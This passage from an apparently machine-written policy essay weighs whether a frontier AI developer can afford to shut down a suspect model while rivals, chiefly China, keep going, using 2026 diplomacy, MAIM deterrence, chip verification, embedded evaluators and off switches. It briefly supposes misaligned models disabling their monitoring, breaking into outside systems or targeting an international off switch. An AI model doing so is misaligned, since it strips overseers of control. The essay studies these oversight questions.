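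Unreciprocated restraint is easy to forget. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. Two or three cases from one rivalry aren't enough to estimate how likely rivals are to follow an AI developer that stops. But they suggest that a stop is more likely to last when each side can see the other keeping to it and has little desire to resume what it gave up.

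### The Chinese reaction and the agreements since

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development across the whole field, not for action on any one suspect model. Fear of a catastrophe had by then put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

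Both governments rejected calls for an AI slowdown. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. On the same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* adds that Beijing said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook".

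Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei asked for a slowdown in the same essay in which he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. They saw Amodei's call for a slowdown as a way to protect the American lead.

A real accident seems to have made a different impression. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for China and the United States to keep talking. It also expresses regret that China hasn't set out its own aims for the talks, leaving the United States to shape them. The commentary comes from one university centre, not the Chinese government, but it fits the idea that evidence of a fault persuades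 a rival more readily than an appeal for restraint.

The two governments have since agreed on a few things. The table below separates the agreements in official statements from those reported only in what officials told reporters. The May entries come from Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and the September entries come from Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The November entries come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

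| Meeting in 2026 | Official statements | Remarks to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announced a dialogue between the governments on AI; the White House didn't formally confirm it at the time | Trump said the leaders had talked about guardrails |
| Washington, September | The US announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with a session by November, and a channel for reporting incidents; China said the two could continue their dialogue and that AI must stay under human control | Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leading AI powers needed more transparency |
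| Shenzhen, November | China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed, without details; Bessent said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI |

None of this obliges either country to stop anything. Lonergan points out that the September measures have no enforcement or verification and don't change the balance of AI power. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made each side less likely to misread the other.

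The incident channel could still help with a suspect system. If American engineers traced a dangerous fault to a common training method, officials could use the channel to tell Beijing, though Beijing might not be able to do much with the message. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreement between leaders achieves little without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up. It warns that without them the countries will have "a channel rather than a process".

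### The strategic cost of carrying on

Keeping a suspect system running can also hurt a state strategically if it provokes the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman warned about. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state making a bid for dominance through AI should expect other states to sabotage it, because losing control of the AI would endanger everyone and keeping control would leave its rivals at its mercy.

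The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the leading AI powers' position. They believe it could be stable if states made clear in advance how they would escalate, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside them.

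If a shutdown would spare the developer an expected loss of *X* units from sabotage, its evidence threshold falls to

(*C* + *S* − *X*) / (*L* + *S*)

In the running example, an *X* of 5 units lowers the threshold from 18.3% to 14.2%. *X* would have to be about 13 units for a single alarm to justify a shutdown, which means something like a 13% chance of an attack as bad as the disaster itself.

A shutdown avoids this loss only if the rival knows about the shutdown and feels safer because of it. A company that withdraws one model but keeps training a stronger one probably does little to reassure a hostile state. The worst combination may be to let a warning sign become public and leave the model running, because a rival then learns that the system is powerful and possibly out of control.

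There are good reasons to doubt that states would attack. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr raises several objections to MAIM.

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
- Spies are unlikely to know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
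- A state that got to superintelligence before the attack came could then prevent it, which gives each side a reason to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other so nervously that a misreading could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Such complacency would also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control. A public warning sign from a frontier model could end that complacency, which would have both a good effect and a bad one.

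Root is less reassuring. In the simplest version of his model, a single round between the United States and China, each country does best by sabotaging the other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. This result depends on the payoffs he assumes, and covert sabotage is a much smaller step than a strike on a nuclear power.

Beliefs about a first-mover advantage may matter as much as whether one exists. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. The crisis was imaginary, so the exercises are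 weak evidence about what a real government would do.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one country can dominate. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, invest in intelligence and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants *resilience*: stronger cyber security, backup systems, dispersed data centres and a population that knows how to cope with disruption. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue for being able to withstand whatever a rival does with AI, and they propose neither winning the race nor slowing it.

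Resilience lowers the strategic cost of a stop without any help from the rival, because a country that can withstand an adversary's better AI loses less by being behind for a few months. If resilience cut that cost in the running example from 20 units to 10, the threshold would fall from 18.3% to 10.9%. The cost would have to fall below 5.9 units for a single alarm to justify a stop.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

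A rival has less reason to race if it doesn't expect the winner to destroy it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't *trample* them, meaning use powerful AI against their survival. Restraint in this sense is a promise about how a country will use its AI, and the country can keep developing it.

Anyone can make such a promise, so it has to be hard for a country with bad intentions to fake. Patell and Guest look first at *costly signals*. A government can tie its hands, for example by making a public pledge that would damage its reputation if it broke it. It can also give up something at the start that it can never recover. A development pause is partly a signal of the second kind, because the lost months can't be recovered.

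Two problems weaken these signals. Patell and Guest call the first the *power shift*. A pledge that binds a country today may not bind it once AI has made it far stronger than everyone else. If an aggressive government would lose 10 units in reputation by breaking the pledge but gain 100 by overpowering a rival, it can behave well until it is strong enough and then break its word. The second is the *type shift*, in which a government that meant what it said later changes, because different people take office or power changes those already there.

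A *foreclosure guarantee* would avoid both problems by making trampling very difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest concede that the more effective mechanisms are speculative and may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. One measure they say a government could start on now is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

A leading country can reassure a rival more easily if the rival is unsure how dangerous the leader is. Suppose a rival would take drastic action if it saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would trample it. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give any country that much power, a 50% chance that the United States will get there first if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then abuse its position. The combined chance is 15%. The United States could bring this below 10%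 by reducing only the last figure, from 60% to just under 40%. If the rival were certain that AI can give a country that much power and that the United States will get there first, the last figure would have to fall below 10%, which would be far harder to achieve.

All this has little immediate relevance to a leading developer with a suspect model. It might matter most when the developer restarts, because a rival that trusts the developer's intentions is less likely to treat a repaired and more capable model as a new threat.

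### Which arrangements help with a single system

Several proposals would more directly reduce the strategic disadvantage of stopping. Most of their supporters have a general pause in mind, and some of the proposals would do little to help a developer that wants to withdraw one model.

| Arrangement | Use for one suspect system | Use for a general pause |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on chips and data centres | Little, since the same chips can run other models | High, if few chips escape the checks |
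| Outside evaluators inside companies | High, if they see the evidence early | Some, at companies that admit them |
| Warning signs that bind both sides | High, if both sides look for the signs | Only if the agreed response includes a halt to training |
| A government power to block a model | High within one country | Some, if it also covers training |
| An international off switch | Some, if the model runs only in known data centres | High, as this is its purpose |
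| Trade pressure | Very little, because it works slowly | Some, if the threat is believable |

### Checking chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states track chip sales and stocks and use software built into each chip to report its location. They want this mainly to keep chips from terrorists and smugglers, but inspectors would need much the same records to check that a country had stopped training. The inspectors would also have to find out what the chips in each data centre were doing.

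Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers the chip supply chain a real source of leverage but worries about hidden *algorithmic progress*, which, as noted earlier, is also a weakness of Fithian and Holliday's plan for a long pause. Researchers can work on better methods almost anywhere, and inspectors would struggle to detect it. If a country hid 5% of its chips and its methods became three times as efficient every year, then after a little under three years the hidden chips could do as much as its whole stock could at the start. The plan is meant to last ten years or more.

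Good verification can also make the late stage of a race more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states that both know AGI may be unsafe. While neither is close to building it, verification removes the fear that drives them to race. Near the end, a state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The paper proposes sharing the gains from AGI so that coming second isn't ruinous, which resembles the AI Futures Project's idea of letting other countries catch up.

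Counting chips does little to confirm that a developer has shut down one suspect model, because the same chips can run an older model and someone may have kept a copy of the suspect model's weights elsewhere. An inspector would need access to the developer's systems to see which model was running.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems on the same terms as employees. TechRadar quotes him as saying the evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety measures, report on incidents and assess the alignment of models during training. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering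 four outside organisations, including METR.

An evaluator who sees a model's logs during training can help separate false alarms from real faults, and judging by the earlier numbers, a low rate of false alarms greatly benefits a developer with a rival. An evaluator working at two companies could also tell both that their models shared a fault without revealing how either company trained its model, so neither would have to rely on its competitor's word.

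Embedded evaluators only observe and report. The company still decides whether to stop and bears the strategic cost if it does. Redactions can also remove the most important information, as happened when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. And the Chinese government has no particular reason to believe an American nonprofit that vouches for an American company.

Admitting Chinese evaluators, or sharing tests with them, would raise another problem. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that developers can use some safety work to make models more capable. A test of a model's hacking ability can also be used to train models to hack. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to designs that need less computing power but are no safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*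 (2025) argues that the risk differs a lot between areas of safety research, so rivals might begin with the lowest-risk areas.

### Warning signs that bind both sides

Rivals could agree in advance that a developer must withdraw any model that behaves in certain ways, such as disabling its monitoring or breaking into an outside system. How this affects the strategic disadvantage of a shutdown depends on who has to stop.

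If each side must withdraw only its own model, the strategic cost of a shutdown falls when the same fault shows up in both, because the competitor must then withdraw its model too. If the competitor's model has a 50% chance of tripping the trigger whenever the developer's does, the expected strategic cost in the running example drops from 20 units to 10, which is still too high for a single alarm to justify a shutdown.

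If a warning sign in either model requires both sides to stop, neither falls behind by stopping, and the threshold returns to 2%, the same as without a rival. But a trailing company could then halt the leader by letting one of its own models misbehave. The rule would need an independent check that the sign was genuine, and probably a time limit.

Either version penalises careful monitoring, because a developer that monitors well finds more warning signs than one that barely tests, and so would stop more often. The agreement would therefore also have to set a minimum amount of testing, and the parties would need some way to check that it was done.

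A trigger based on how advanced a system is would be even harder to apply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the contest into four phases based on which country is close to AGI or has it, and notes that the phases may blur if AGI doesn't arrive at a visible moment. A concrete event, such as a disabled logging tool, makes a better trigger, though people can still argue about what caused it.

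Governments have barely begun to define basic terms. Before the autumn talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the US and China to try to agree on what counts as a frontier model, among other definitions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Some analysts doubt that China would keep to such rules. NIPP (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China has a record of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing its obligations. It expects AI regulation to hold back the United States far more than China. This objection is serious for rules on development, where a country can gain by cheating, but weaker for a rule on withdrawing misaligned models, because a country that ignores a real warning endangers itself.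 That danger would only motivate Beijing to comply if it believed the warning.

### A government power to block a model

A government that can order a model out of use can also order every company in the country to check for the same fault and withdraw any model that has it. Companies would then not fall behind their domestic competitors. If the competitor in the running example is in the same country and both have to stop, the threshold falls from 18.3% to 2%. If the competitor is abroad, the order does not change the strategic cost.

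The US government has already used something like this power informally. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. The administration was apparently worried about what a rival might do with the models, not about the models' own aims. Rivalry is usually given as a reason to keep a system running, but here it was a reason to withdraw one.

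The case shows that a government can act quickly against particular models when it wants to. It is weaker evidence of what the same government would do if the suspect model were its best defence against Chinese hackers. Officials might even order a company to keep running a model it would rather shut down. A law that set the grounds for blocking a model and required officials to publish their reasons would make it harder to give such an order quietly.

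### Brakes and off switches

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, wants humanity to be able to stop, even if it never does. He calls this "building the brakes". He argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that humanity could end if developers don't have enough time before they build the next one. Some opponents of restraint admit this could realistically happen, and Carlsmith says their plan for that case amounts to dying.

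The argument suits a developer that can't yet tell whether its model is dangerous, because to prepare, it only has to accept that stronger evidence might come. Brakes would also restore some value to the noisy test that rivalry made worthless in the running example. If they worked on both companies and cut the strategic cost from 20 units to 1, the test would be worth 0.24 units, compared with 0.29 without a rival. If they cut the cost only to 5 units, the test would be worth 0.04.

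MIRI's research agenda, mentioned earlier, goes further. Barnett and Scher want countries to build an *off switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and then use it for a general halt. Countries would have to know where the advanced chips were and be able to stop their use. Because the plan covers running AI systems as well as developing them, the off switch could also help stop a single dangerous model that had spread across data centres in several countries. It couldn't stop a copy running on undeclared chips. It would also be a valuable target for hackers, and perhaps for a misaligned system, because it could turn off the world's AI.

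Carlsmith is rather pessimistic about domestic rules and more so about international ones. He distinguishes *red-lighting*, which halts progress, from *green-lighting*, in which somebody approves the next step once it is safe. Red-lighting is easier to design, but an imperfectly enforced halt can't last forever, so somebody eventually has to decide what may resume. An international body that did this might need to see each country's algorithms and other secrets, which the leading country would be very reluctant to share.

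Carlsmith also fears that restraint could do harm. Many international schemes would concentrate AI development among a few actors, and whoever controlled the approved project could become dangerously powerful. A badly designed scheme could also help authoritarian states gain on their rivals. He shares some of Amodei's worry about who would be ahead after a stop. Unlike Amodei, he treats it as a reason to design the mechanism for stopping carefully, and still thinks people should try hard to build one.

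These dangers are much smaller when a shutdown applies to one model at a time. Withdrawing a single model doesn't require centralising the industry, and a country that loses the use of one model for a few months gives up far less than a country that stops all its training. But such a shutdown does nothing about the next model, which may have the same fault.

### Trade pressure

If China won't join a stop willingly, the United States could try to make carrying on expensive. Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue that Washington should be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a deal that slows both countries. They don't want to use the threat to lock in the American lead.

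Suppose China gains 5 units for each month it continues while the United States stops, but would lose 8 units a month if the United States carried out a threat to restrict trade. China should then stop too if it thinks the United States is more than 62.5% likely to carry out the threat. The United States would also lose trade, and China could retaliate, so China may well think the likelihood is lower.

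Current US policy doesn't make the threat more believable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes US technology controls as caught between bargaining over them with China and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. A country that grants exceptions to its chip controls as part of one deal will find it harder to convince anyone in the next negotiation that it would sacrifice much more trade for AI safety.

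Pressure would also strengthen the belief among Qi's experts that an American slowdown is disguised containment. Pressure might work better if the United States had stopped first and could point to what it had given up. Even then, sanctions take months to have an effect, and a developer with a suspect model has to decide within a week whether to shut it down. Its best chance of getting competitors to stop too is probably to show them the logs.
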